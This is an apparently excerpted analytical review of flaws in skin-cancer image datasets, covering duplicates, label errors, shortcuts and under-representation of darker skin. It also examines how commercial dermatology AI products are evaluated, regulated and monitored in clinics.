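| All | 71,372 | 14,310 | 57,062 |

Removing duplicates eliminated the entire 2018 training set because it was HAM10000, which ISIC had included in full in later sets. ISIC (2020) publishes its own list of 425 duplicates for the 2020 set, close to the 433 that Cassidy and colleagues deleted.

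The training and test sets of any single contest shared at most three identical files, but sets from different years can overlap heavily. Smaller copies of 594 of the 600 images in the 2017 test set appear in the 2019 training set, so a developer who trained a network on the 2019 set and tested it on the 2017 set would be testing almost entirely on images used in training.

Cassidy and colleagues also surveyed 35 prominent papers that used ISIC images. Twenty-two combined several collections, but only five of the 35 mentioned removing duplicates. Some of the other 30 may have removed duplicates without saying so, or combined collections that do not overlap. The survey therefore shows that the risk is widespread, but not that those 30 papers reported wrong results.

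### How a copy inflates a score

Suppose a classifier gets 70 per cent of new images right but has memorised its training images and gets all of those right. If a fifth of the test images are also in the training set, its measured accuracy is

0.2 × 1.00 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.76

The extra six points would disappear in a clinic. Images copied across the training and test sets inflate the score even if their diagnoses are wrong, because both copies usually have the same wrong label.

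They can also make the worse of two classifiers score higher. A second classifier that has memorised less might get 74 per cent of new images right but only 80 per cent of the copies. It would score 0.752 and rank below the first, although it would be more accurate on new patients.

If one group has a larger share of its test images copied in the training set, the measured accuracy gap between groups changes too. Suppose true accuracy is 0.70 on lighter skin and 0.55 on darker skin, and a tenth of the lighter test images and half of the darker ones have copies in the training set. If the classifier gets every copied image right, the measured accuracies are 0.73 and 0.775, so it seems to do better on darker skin.

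Developers can accidentally put copies of the same photograph in both the training and test sets when they rebalance a collection. If they repeat each photograph of type VI skin 12 times and then put a random 80 per cent of the images into the training set, almost every type VI test image will have a copy there. They can prevent this by splitting the images first and repeating only those in the training set.

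It is harder to establish how much the copies inflated published results. Cassidy and colleagues trained 19 networks on a cleaned set with equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions. The best had an AUROC of 0.80 on the 2020 test set, but on the 2017 test set, whose copies had been removed from the training data, the AUROCs ranged from 0.46 to 0.56, about what guessing would give. The low scores might mean that earlier successes on the 2017 images owed a lot to copies, but they could also be due to the networks starting from random weights and having only 7,848 training images. Training the same networks with the copies left in would separate the two explanations.

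### Several photographs of one lesion

Checksums can't detect that two different photographs show the same mole. Cassidy and colleagues deliberately kept such photographs, because a change of magnification or angle can help a network learn. The balanced set they recommend is now on the ISIC Archive website as *ISIC Balanced*, with 9,810 images but only 6,558 identified lesions and 1,513 identified patients. A random split could easily put the same lesion, or the same patient, on both sides.

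Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, found images of the same lesions in both the training and test sets of DermaMNIST, a popular version of HAM10000 with very small images. HAM10000's 10,015 images show 7,470 lesions, of which 1,956 appear in more than one image. DermaMNIST's makers had split the collection by image, not by lesion, so 641 lesions appeared in both sets, an overlap that the audit puts at 886 images. Abhishek and colleagues moved every image of these lesions into the training set, which kept all the data but made the test set smaller.

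This repair relies on HAM10000's lesion numbers, so they checked those too. They compared the embeddings of all 50 million pairs of images and took the 1,000 most similar pairs. A person then checked each of these pairs whose lesion numbers differed, and found 18 that showed the same lesion. All 18 were among the 500 most similar pairs, so few others are likely to remain. They also looked at the least similar images with the same lesion number and found no mistakes. HAM10000's lesion numbers are therefore almost entirely reliable, and the fault was in how DermaMNIST's makers had used the collection.

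Abhishek and colleagues also found duplicates and wrong labels in Fitzpatrick 17k, which had no fixed test set. When Groh and colleagues split the images at random, copies could land in both the training and test sets and raise accuracy. When they trained on two skin types and tested on the other four, copies of a photograph would usually have stayed in the same set, because most would have the same skin-type label. Duplicates are therefore less likely to explain the result on type V skin, where the smaller training set, with more similar skin types, gave about twice the accuracy.

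### Ranking suspects by distance

Nobody can check 50 million pairs by eye, so auditors need a way to put the most suspicious images first. *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits* (2023) describes SelfClean, a tool that ranks images using the distances between their embeddings. Two images that are very close together may be duplicates. An image far from all the others, such as a picture of a form, may not belong in the collection. An image closer to images with another diagnosis than to images with its own may have the wrong label.

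The tool's ranking of near duplicates scored high on AUROC, at 0.92 to 1.00 across six tests, but its average precision, which measures how many of the top-ranked pairs are real duplicates, ranged only from 0.004 to 0.51. The two scores can differ this much because duplicates are so rare among all possible pairs. A collection of 10,000 images has about 50 million possible pairs. Suppose 100 of them are duplicates, and a tool flags all 100 along with one in 10,000 of the other pairs. Its AUROC is above 0.999, but the auditor has to look through about 5,000 false alarms to find the 100 duplicates.

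Label errors were harder to rank in some tests, with AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.99. An image of a disease on darker skin could be flagged by mistake. If a collection has few such images, the network may place them far from images of the same disease on lighter skin, and automatically deleting flagged images could remove the ones the collection most needs. For *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, several dermatologists therefore confirmed the flagged problems before the team removed stray images and near duplicates from six dermatology test sets. The team published corrected file lists, so other researchers can use the cleaned sets without repeating the review.

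A much larger search for duplicate radiology scans shows how much automatic methods can miss. In *Dataset Collections*, Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026) searched 564,885 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets. They shrank each scan to a grid of 16 × 16 × 16 points and recorded whether each point was brighter or darker than the scan's median, which gave a string of 4,096 ones and zeros. They treated two scans as duplicates if their strings differed in at most 100 places. Small changes in brightness or resolution barely affect the string, though they would completely change a checksum.

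This method found 56,051 duplicate pairs. Adjusting it to particular datasets and tracing their history by hand added another 62,436, more than half of the final total of 118,487. The team checked 1,000 pairs that the method flagged, and 989 were real duplicates. They also checked 4,000 pairs above the cut-off, each made up of a scan and its closest match, and found 974 duplicates. The method doesn't detect duplicates that have been flipped, rotated or cropped.

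Removing the known copies would shrink the collection by only 7.2 per cent, but the copies are spread across many datasets. When 782 small datasets from one repository are counted as one, 136 of the remaining 253 share scans with at least one other. A developer might therefore train on one dataset and test "externally" on another without realising that both contain the same patients. Kirchhoff and colleagues published the strings so that hospitals can check for overlaps without sharing their scans.

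### G-AUDIT and clues in the records

A collection with no duplicates or wrong labels can still contain shortcuts. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed G-AUDIT to find them before training. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) explain that a recorded attribute, such as the camera or the patient's age, is a potential shortcut if it helps to predict the diagnosis (utility) and a network can detect it in the image (detectability).

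Utility is the mutual information between the attribute and the diagnosis,

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

where H(Y) measures how uncertain the diagnosis is, and H(Y | A) how uncertain it remains once the attribute is known. In the earlier example with 1,000 lesions, detecting ink lowered a network's average loss from 0.33 to 0.24. The difference, 0.09, is the mutual information between ink and melanoma. Drenkow and colleagues rescale the measure so that 1 means that the attribute gives the diagnosis away completely, and adjust it for the agreement expected by chance. On that scale the ink would score just under 0.3.

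Detectability is MI(A; Â), the mutual information between an image's true attribute A and the attribute Â that a network predicts from the image. The collection is divided into parts, and each part is held back in turn while the network trains on the rest, so every prediction is for an image that was not in its training data.

The diagnosis could distort this measure. Cancer is more common in older patients, so a network could partly guess a patient's age by recognising cancer, even if nothing else in the image showed age. To prevent this, the team trains separate networks on malignant and benign images when the disease affects how the image looks.

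They applied the method to ISIC's 2019 training set, with the diagnoses reduced to malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Body site | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour (Fitzpatrick type) | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image's original dimensions scored highest on both measures. They probably reveal the camera or the clinic, though they have no medical connection to cancer. The networks could still detect the original height and width after the team had resized every image to 224 × 224 pixels. This fits Bissoto, Valle and Avila's suspicion that networks use equipment differences that people can't see.

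A utility of 0.05 is low. If half the lesions were malignant, a yes-or-no clue with that utility would match the diagnosis about 63 per cent of the time. To estimate the harm from such a clue, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images and varied how closely it followed the diagnosis. They then tested the networks on images where the mark always indicated the wrong answer. When the mark's utility matched that of year or image size, the AUROC was about 0.2 lower than on images where the mark followed the diagnosis as it had in training. In a clinic, a clue such as the type of camera would rarely point to the wrong diagnosis for every patient, so the loss should be smaller.

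An attribute can have a high utility score without being a fault. Age has the fourth-highest utility because older people have more skin cancer, and a doctor would use age too.

G-AUDIT also can't test anything that nobody has recorded. According to the paper, it would automatically find clues such as the chest drains that a radiologist had noticed by eye, but only if someone had first recorded which X-rays show a drain. The ISIC table has no row for ink, rulers or hair.

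In an August 2026 Jerusalem Post report on G-AUDIT, Mathias Unberath, one of the tool's developers, described a collection that combines images from a cancer clinic and a general clinic. The clinics use different cameras, and the cancer clinic often places a ruler beside the lesion. A network that learns to rely on the ruler and the camera will make mistakes on phone photographs. Unberath called this a health disparity, which it would be if the people who rely on phone photographs differ from the clinics' patients, but G-AUDIT doesn't measure that difference.

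### What a utility of zero means for skin colour

The last row of the table shows that networks can partly recognise skin type in the images tested from the 2019 collection, but that this doesn't help them predict whether a lesion is malignant. Skin type is therefore not a useful shortcut in those images, though the collection may still have other problems with skin colour.

The utility of skin colour does not measure whether the collection has enough images of darker skin. Suppose that 9,990 of 10,000 images show lighter skin and ten show darker skin, and that a fifth of the lesions in each group are malignant. The utility of skin colour is exactly zero, but a network has only two examples of cancer on darker skin to learn from.

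Having few images of darker skin can hide a real association between skin tone and malignancy. If four of the ten lesions on darker skin were malignant, twice the rate on lighter skin, the utility would still round to 0.000, because ten images barely affect an average over 10,000.

The zero may also be based entirely on patients with lighter or medium skin. The team left out every image with a missing attribute and did not report how many remained. ISIC rarely records skin type, and Pope and colleagues found no images labelled type V or VI in its archive.

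### Skinmap's estimate of who is missing

*A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (January 2026) addresses representation directly. The researchers combined 29 public collections, containing 1,135,082 images, into an atlas called Skinmap. They ran each image through 11 networks and combined the results into a single embedding of 1,024 numbers. They then trained simple models on the images with known skin type, age, sex or origin to predict these details for the rest.

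By this estimate, 5.8 per cent of the images show darker skin, while 43.8 per cent of people who visit dermatologists worldwide have darker skin. Children appear in 3.0 per cent of the images but make up 31.2 per cent of the comparison population.

Nearly all the skin types behind the 5.8 per cent figure are predictions, because at most about 3 per cent of the images had a label. The team scored the predictions with macro-F1, which averages the F1 score over the categories so that rare skin types count as much as common ones.

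| Test images | Macro-F1 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back images, six skin types | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Held-back images, grouped skin types | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| Diverse Dermatology Images | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| PAD-UFES-20 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The predictions are fairly good for broad groups of skin types but poor for individual types, particularly in PAD-UFES-20, which has very few patients with darker skin. Most mistakes were between neighbouring types. The five dermatologists who labelled 150 images agreed with the model more than with each other, though that comparison combined all the predicted details.

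Even a small error rate matters when a group is rare. If the true share of darker skin is p, the predicted share is

p × (share of darker skin recognised) + (1 − p) × (share of other skin mislabelled as darker)

If the model correctly labels 80 per cent of the images of darker skin and mislabels 3 per cent of the others as darker, a predicted share of 5.8 per cent would mean a true share of 3.6 per cent. With rates of 70 and 1 per cent, the same predicted share would mean a true share of 7.0 per cent.

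The team argues that the predictions are sound because they give roughly the same mix of skin types as the labelled images. This is weak support, since a model trained on those images will tend to reproduce their mix. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on precise predictions. For the true share to equal 43.8 per cent, the model would have to miss about 87 per cent of images of darker skin, which is hard to reconcile with its results on Diverse Dermatology Images.

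### Choosing the comparison population

The 43.8 per cent benchmark matters more. The team based it on global population figures and two studies, one of dermatology outpatients by race, sex and age, and one of how well race and other features predict Fitzpatrick type. The team doesn't show how it combined these sources. Race predicts skin type only roughly, so the estimate is uncertain.

People who visit a dermatologist for any reason are a sensible comparison group for a program that diagnoses all skin diseases. For a melanoma classifier, the comparison group might be people with melanoma. Black patients have about 0.4 per cent of US melanomas, so by that standard a 5.8 per cent share would be well above proportional. Neither comparison shows how many cancers on darker skin the collections contain, which determines whether anyone can train or test a cancer classifier on darker skin.

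The total gives little indication of that number because it implies about 66,000 images of darker skin across every kind of skin condition. Two collections supply 72 per cent of all the images in Skinmap, so the overall percentage mostly describes them. One contains images of lesions cropped from whole-body photographs for ISIC's 2024 contest, and the other, Derm1M, comes from educational material on the web.

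Percentages of such a large total can also obscure a small but useful collection. The team describes the category of children with darker skin as "effectively empty", but Skinmap includes 4,145 images from PASSION, many of them showing children in Africa. These images make up less than 0.4 per cent of the atlas, but could still be valuable to someone building a program for childhood rashes.

The breakdown by disease is more useful for deciding what to collect. The number of diseases with images of lighter skin has kept growing, while the number with images of darker skin has stayed close to zero. The team also looked for holes in the atlas, which are nearly empty regions surrounded by regions with images. The clearest hole was surrounded by images of nail disease. Acral melanomas can grow under the nails, so this gap may also matter for cancer on darker skin.

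### New images and overlapping collections

Skinmap also measures how much each year's new images add. For each new image, the team finds the most similar images from earlier years and averages the distances to them, where distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings. They average this over the year's images, then divide by the same average for a random sample of earlier images. A ratio of 1 means that the new images are, on average, no more unusual than the earlier ones.

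The ratio has stayed close to 1 in recent years, although the number of images has grown quickly. It jumped in 2024, when ISIC released its 401,059 lesions from whole-body photographs. Those photographs came almost entirely from fair-skinned adults, so the jump was due to a new way of taking pictures rather than new kinds of patient. PASSION appeared in the same year but supplied only about 1 per cent of that year's images, too few to affect the average much. A funder who chose projects by this ratio could favour one with an unusual camera over a clinic whose patients are missing from the archives.

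To find overlapping collections, the team compared their embeddings with the Fréchet distance,

FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where μ is the average embedding of a collection, Σ describes how its embeddings spread out around that average, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is zero if two collections have the same average and spread. It was close to zero for Fitzpatrick 17k and SkinCAP, a newer collection that largely reuses its images. Testing a classifier on SkinCAP after training it on Fitzpatrick 17k would therefore not be an external test, despite the different name. ISIC's 2017 contest images were similarly close to those of a New York cancer centre, Memorial Sloan Kettering.

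The paper concludes that many published external tests may be internal ones. A small Fréchet distance is a good reason to suspect this, but it doesn't prove that two collections share images, because two halves of a hospital's archive with no patients in common would also have a distance near zero. A test across those halves would show little about how a network performs at other hospitals, but the network couldn't score well by memorising the test images. Only a comparison of individual images can distinguish shared images from similar ones.

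Skinmap probably counts some pictures more than once. Its team removed duplicates by matching identification numbers, which doesn't work when a new collection renumbers old images. The total of 1.1 million includes all 4,000 images from SkinCAP as well as those from Fitzpatrick 17k. Two other collections on the list, SD-128 and CAN5600, each have 5,619 images, so they may be the same pictures.

### From finding a fault to narrowing a gap

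Little direct evidence shows that acting on these audits makes classifiers fairer. Drenkow and colleagues present their results as hypotheses for developers to test, and did not retrain a skin classifier on a repaired collection. The Skinmap team recommends which images to collect next but has not shown what effect adding them would have. Cassidy and colleagues did train on cleaned images, but their benchmark gives overall scores and no results by skin type.

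Removing duplicates is unlikely to narrow a real gap by much, because it adds no patients. It mainly makes the measurement of the gap more accurate, and the gap may turn out to be larger than it seemed. Correcting labels could help more if the errors mostly affected one group, which an auditor can check by comparing label error rates between groups.

The indirect evidence is strongest for adding images of missing groups. When Larrazabal and colleagues added the missing sex to a training set of chest X-rays, accuracy for that sex recovered. When Daneshjou and colleagues fine-tuned two skin classifiers on a set that included about 29 cancers on darker skin, the AUROC gap between lighter and darker skin closed on images from the same clinics. Both teams already knew which group was missing, so an audit that correctly identifies such a group could plausibly lead to the same benefit.

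For shortcuts, the closest evidence comes from Olesen and colleagues, who used a test set in which equal proportions of men and women had chest drains. They changed the test set but not the classifier, so a hospital using the same classifier would still see the original gap until someone retrained it on data in which drains no longer predicted the diagnosis.

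## Skin-cancer products in clinics and on phones, from 2020

Companies that sell skin-cancer software rarely publish its training images, so outsiders usually can't audit those images as they have audited the public collections. Outsiders can test the finished product, but most published tests include too few cancers on darker skin to show whether it works as well there as on lighter skin.

### Phone apps

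In 2020 Freeman and colleagues reviewed studies of phone apps that assess skin-cancer risk. They found only nine studies, covering six apps, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* (2020), a US health agency's summary. One app, SkinVision, had a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 78 per cent in two studies that together included 61 cancers. Physics World's *Smartphone apps fall short on skin cancer diagnosis* reports that the reviewers expected it to do worse in practice, because the studies were small and did not test the app as the public would use it. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, reports that Freeman and colleagues did not discuss skin tone.

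Murad Alam of Northwestern University led a direct comparison of ten apps, published on 1 December 2026. His team used two photographs from each of 193 patients who had at least one lesion with a confirmed diagnosis. *Приложения с искусственным интеллектом плохо распознали рак кожи*, a Russian news report (Гоменюк, 2026), gives sensitivities from 42.2 to 96.4 per cent and specificities from 0 to 80 per cent for cancers and precancerous lesions. Two apps reached 90 per cent sensitivity and one reached about 80 per cent specificity, but none did both.

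The patients had 20 melanomas between them. One app missed all 20, according to ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026). Two apps found every melanoma, but their specificity was at most 15 per cent, meaning they wrongly flagged at least 85 of every 100 harmless lesions. Twenty cases are enough to identify a useless app, but too few to confirm that an app is good, because one that finds all 20 could still have a true sensitivity as low as 83 per cent.

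Neither news report gives results by skin type or describes the apps' training images, so these failures aren't evidence of biased data. The sample was also too small to measure a gap in melanoma detection between skin types. At current US rates, about one melanoma in 250 is in a Black patient, so a sample of 20 melanomas would usually include none from Black patients.

In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, Shah and Agarwal (2026) did choose images of varied skin tones, testing ChatGPT and three skin-scanning apps on 102 photographs from Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI). Of these, 51 showed malignant lesions. If the malignant cases were spread evenly across DDI's three skin-type groups, each group would have 17, again too few to detect a moderate gap between groups.

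Accuracy on photographs also doesn't show whether an app helps its users. In a Dutch trial of nearly 20,000 people with the same health insurance plan, those given free access to an app were no more likely to receive a skin-cancer diagnosis within a year than those without it. But they made more healthcare visits for harmless lesions, according to MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps*.

### Quantus Skin in the Basque Country

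Civio's *Mole or cancer?* (2025) investigates Quantus Skin, a program that the Basque health service was preparing to use in its clinics. General practitioners would send the hospital's dermatologists a photograph of a suspicious lesion and the program's estimate of the chance that it was malignant. The estimate would help determine which patients were seen first.

The maker, Transmural Biotech, trained the program on about 56,000 images from the ISIC archive and then on images of 513 patients, all of them white, from the Ramón y Cajal Hospital in Madrid. The Basque contract, which was worth €1.6 million and also covered other software, required sensitivity and specificity of at least 85 per cent. In a published study by dermatologists at the Madrid hospital and optics researchers, the program's sensitivity for melanoma was 69.1 per cent and its specificity was 80.2 per cent.

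The company's chief executive, David Fernández Rodríguez, blamed photographs that did not follow the instructions, and told Civio that cropping them properly improved the results. He said that family doctors in the Basque trials had the same difficulty and needed training. But the doctors in the Madrid study were dermatologists who specialise in photographing suspicious lesions. If they could not take suitable pictures, family doctors are likely to find it harder.

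Fernández Rodríguez also pointed to the program's negative predictive value, the share of lesions called harmless that are harmless. This figure is a poor guide when melanoma is rare. Suppose a clinic checks 1,000 lesions, of which ten are melanomas. With the published sensitivity and specificity, the program would label about 794 harmless lesions and three melanomas as harmless, giving a negative predictive value of 99.6 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for a program that called every lesion harmless.

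The Madrid researchers argued that a triage tool should favour specificity, to keep specialist clinics from overcrowding. Josep Malvehy, a dermatologist in Barcelona, told Civio that he would expect a sensitivity of at least 92 per cent. The right balance between the two depends partly on what happens to patients with a low score, because a missed melanoma does less harm if the patient waits a little longer for a dermatologist than if the patient never sees one.

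The study did not examine skin colour, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. The sensitivity of 69.1 per cent is therefore not evidence of a gap between groups. A shortage of darker skin in the training set is also unlikely to explain that figure if the study's patients resembled the hospital patients in the training set. The program's performance on darker skin is unknown. More than 60,000 Basque residents come from North or sub-Saharan Africa, and nearly 164,000 come from Latin America. Asked about this, Fernández Rodríguez said, "What I am making available is a tool, with its limitations." The Basque government stated in its public catalogue of algorithms that the program needed no measures to promote equality. The health service told Civio that it was still testing the program and would decide based on the results.

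### DermaSensor and DERM

DermaSensor is a handheld device for family doctors in the US. It shines light on a lesion and measures how the tissue scatters it, rather than classifying a photograph, then returns either "investigate further" or "monitor", as The Hospitalist explains. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in January 2024 for patients aged 40 and over, for use alongside the doctor's own examination, according to Practical Dermatology's *FDA Gives Nod to Marketing DermaSensor for Skin Lesion Evaluation* (2024).

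OncoTherapy Network's *FDA Clears Non-Invasive AI Device for Skin Cancer Detection* reports the device's results by skin type. Patients with types IV to VI made up 28 per cent of the total and had 48 skin cancers. For these patients, sensitivity was 92 per cent and the AUROC was 0.764, compared with 96 per cent and 0.779 for patients with types I to III.

This is better evidence than exists for most products, and it suggests that any gap is small. But the 92 per cent sensitivity comes from detecting 44 of 48 cancers, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 80 to 97 per cent. The group also includes skin type IV, so sensitivity for types V and VI alone could be lower. The 48 cancers combine melanoma with other skin cancers, and the FDA was particularly concerned about melanoma. It required the company to test the product further after launch, in patients representative of the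 US population, including groups with few melanomas in the original studies.

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, analyses dermoscopic images taken with a phone. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* states that it holds a class III CE mark, the European Union's strictest category for medical devices. The phone apps in Freeman and colleagues' review were in class I, which also includes plasters and reading glasses. NICE's earlier briefing, *Digital technologies for the detection of melanoma*, states that the company trained DERM on images from a UK population.

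The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises Britain's National Health Service (NHS) on which technologies to use. Its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) recommended the software DERM for adults with an urgent referral for suspected skin cancer, on condition that the company that makes it collects more evidence over three years. DERM can work without a doctor reviewing each result. For patients with skin types V and VI, however, NICE recommends that a dermatologist review the case after DERM has assessed it, as the company's founder explains in Daly's *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS*.

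In its draft guidance, NICE judged that DERM was probably accurate for people with black or brown skin, but noted that they supplied only about 3 per cent of the data. NICE asks for more information on accuracy in this group in its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging* (2026). Skin Analytics replies in *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* that there is no evidence of worse performance, and that Black and Asian patients have only 0.5 per cent of the UK's skin cancers.

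Both statements can be true, but an absence of evidence is weak reassurance when the numbers are this small. At 0.5 per cent, a study would need about 58,000 skin cancers to include the 290 required to detect a drop in sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.7. Many of those 290 would still be in Asian patients with lighter or medium skin.

A related product, DERM+, found 93.7 per cent of melanomas, 99.2 per cent of basal cell carcinomas and every squamous cell carcinoma in a study that the company presented in March 2026, according to Dermsquared's *AAD* (2026). These figures combine all the patients, so they don't show whether accuracy differed between groups. HealthDay's *AAD* (2026) notes that they come from one model of phone with one lens, so they also don't show how the software performs with other cameras.

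### A foundation model compared with 652 doctors

In July 2026, Anriot and colleagues compared doctors with PanDerm, a dermatology foundation model, on 1,117 cases. They deliberately included rare and difficult lesions and photographs of uneven quality. The doctors and the model had to assign each case one of nine diagnoses. LaGrego (2026) reports these figures in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*.

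| | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Doctors with under 1 year of dermoscopy experience | 59.1% |
| All doctors | 65.9% |
| Doctors with over 10 years of experience | 74.2% |
| Older convolutional network | 56.7% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic images only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with clinical photographs and patient details | 66.3% |

PanDerm did better with less information, so adding photographs and patient details to a model doesn't necessarily help.

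The version of PanDerm that used only dermoscopic images separated malignant from benign lesions with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.78 for the doctors' combined judgement. Its specificity was 94 per cent and its balanced accuracy was 0.82, which implies a sensitivity of only about 70 per cent. A lower threshold would find more cancers, and the high AUROC suggests that the increase in false alarms might be acceptable. The most experienced dermatologists had the highest sensitivity. LaGrego reports no results by skin tone, so the study is evidence of PanDerm's general ability but not of its fairness.

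### What the rules require of the data

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include medical software that needs an independent assessment before sale. Developers must use training and test sets that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also consider where and on whom the product will be used, and check for biases that could harm health. They may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, under strict conditions if they need it to detect and correct bias.

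The law is due to take effect for medical devices in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as August 2028. Article 10 therefore doesn't yet apply to any of the products described here.

"Sufficiently representative" could also mean different things for a skin-cancer classifier. A developer could call a training set representative because it matched the US population, even though very few of its melanomas would come from Black patients. Requiring a minimum number of cancers per group in the test set would be clearer, but few companies could meet that requirement for melanoma on type VI skin.

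In March, FDA (2026) eased the US route to market for optical devices that detect melanoma by moving them from class III, the highest-risk class, to class II. Makers now notify the agency before sale and must meet "special controls", requirements written for that type of device. The order, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices*, covers devices for doctors trained to diagnose skin cancer, as its full title specifies, so it doesn't cover apps for the public.

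The FDA's broader advice on training data is in draft guidance from January 2025. The agency asks makers of AI devices to explain where their data came from, how well the data represent the intended patients and how the device performs in different groups. Such guidance is not legally binding.

### What companies disclose

An AI task force of the European Academy of Dermatology and Venereology reviewed the dermatology apps in Apple's and Google's stores. According to Dermatology Times, only 20 per cent were linked to research indexed in PubMed, a database of medical papers, and only six studies had examined apps after their release. The apps also varied substantially in how well they complied with regulations and how open their makers were, according to a second Dermatology Times article.

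Authorised medical devices also have little evidence from patients. In *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, Shroff (2026) reports that of 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised, 34 were linked to registered prospective trials and three had been tested for outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. Civio found that the training data for most medical-imaging systems in use in Spain has not been published. The region of Asturias planned to introduce two dermatology systems without disclosing even their names.

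The University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) describes a survey in which more than 2,300 patients, doctors and members of the public in the UK chose between hypothetical skin-cancer tools. Avoiding missed cancers mattered most to them, but the range of skin tones used to develop and test a tool also influenced their choices.

### Testing and monitoring at each clinic

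A product that is fair at one hospital is often not fair at another, so a clinic can't rely on the maker's results alone. Antonio López Rueda, a radiologist near Barcelona, told Civio that software developed at a hospital in the city centre wouldn't work at his own in the suburbs, and vice versa. He wants hospitals to retrain products on local data before using them, though he concedes this is very expensive.

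Local testing works well when the affected group is common. At a children's hospital in Barcelona, Ignasi Barber's team tried a chest X-ray model trained on adults and soon noticed many more errors. For example, it flagged the thymus, a gland that is large in young children, as suspicious.

Cancers on darker skin are much harder to monitor because each clinic sees so few. The Virgen del Rocío hospital in Seville diagnoses about 150 melanomas a year, and two or three of them are acral. Its dermatologists left acral melanoma out of their own research classifier and warn users not to use the classifier for it. José Juan Pereyra Rodríguez, who heads a section there, estimates that collecting enough cases locally would take about 50 years.

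A clinic can't detect even a large fault in a product from a few cases a year. Suppose it sees three cancers on darker skin in a year. If the product's sensitivity for them is 0.6, it will find all three 22 per cent of the time. If its sensitivity is 0.9, it will miss at least one 27 per cent of the time. One missed cancer is a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence of the product's sensitivity.

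Clinics can pool their results if they record skin type and diagnosis in the same way. Twenty hospitals like Seville's would together see about 50 acral melanomas a year and reach 290 in about six years. Ashtons' *NICE Evaluates AI Tool for Skin Cancer Triage in Early Value Assessment* lists regular performance monitoring among the safeguards for DERM, but Skin Analytics says that it is responsible for generating evidence for NICE and that individual sites need not take part.

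False alarms are easier to monitor because harmless lesions are common. With 200 harmless lesions on darker skin, a clinic could estimate a specificity of 0.80 to within about six percentage points. But a low rate of false alarms can also be a bad sign. In the DDI study, DeepDerm raised fewer false alarms on darker skin because it flagged fewer lesions of every kind, including cancers. A clinic can therefore treat an unusually low share of flagged lesions in one group as an early warning, before missed cancers appear.

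Missed cancers are also hard to count because a patient whom the software clears may never have a biopsy. The clinic then learns of the mistake only if the patient comes back. NICE's extra review for skin types V and VI provides a second check, but dermatologists judging the DDI photographs also missed more cancers on darker skin. Following up a random sample of cleared patients in person would catch some of the cancers still missed.

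The maker may replace the software before several hospitals have gathered enough cases. If the hospitals keep the images and confirmed diagnoses, they can run each new version on all the earlier cases, provided the maker has not used those images for training.
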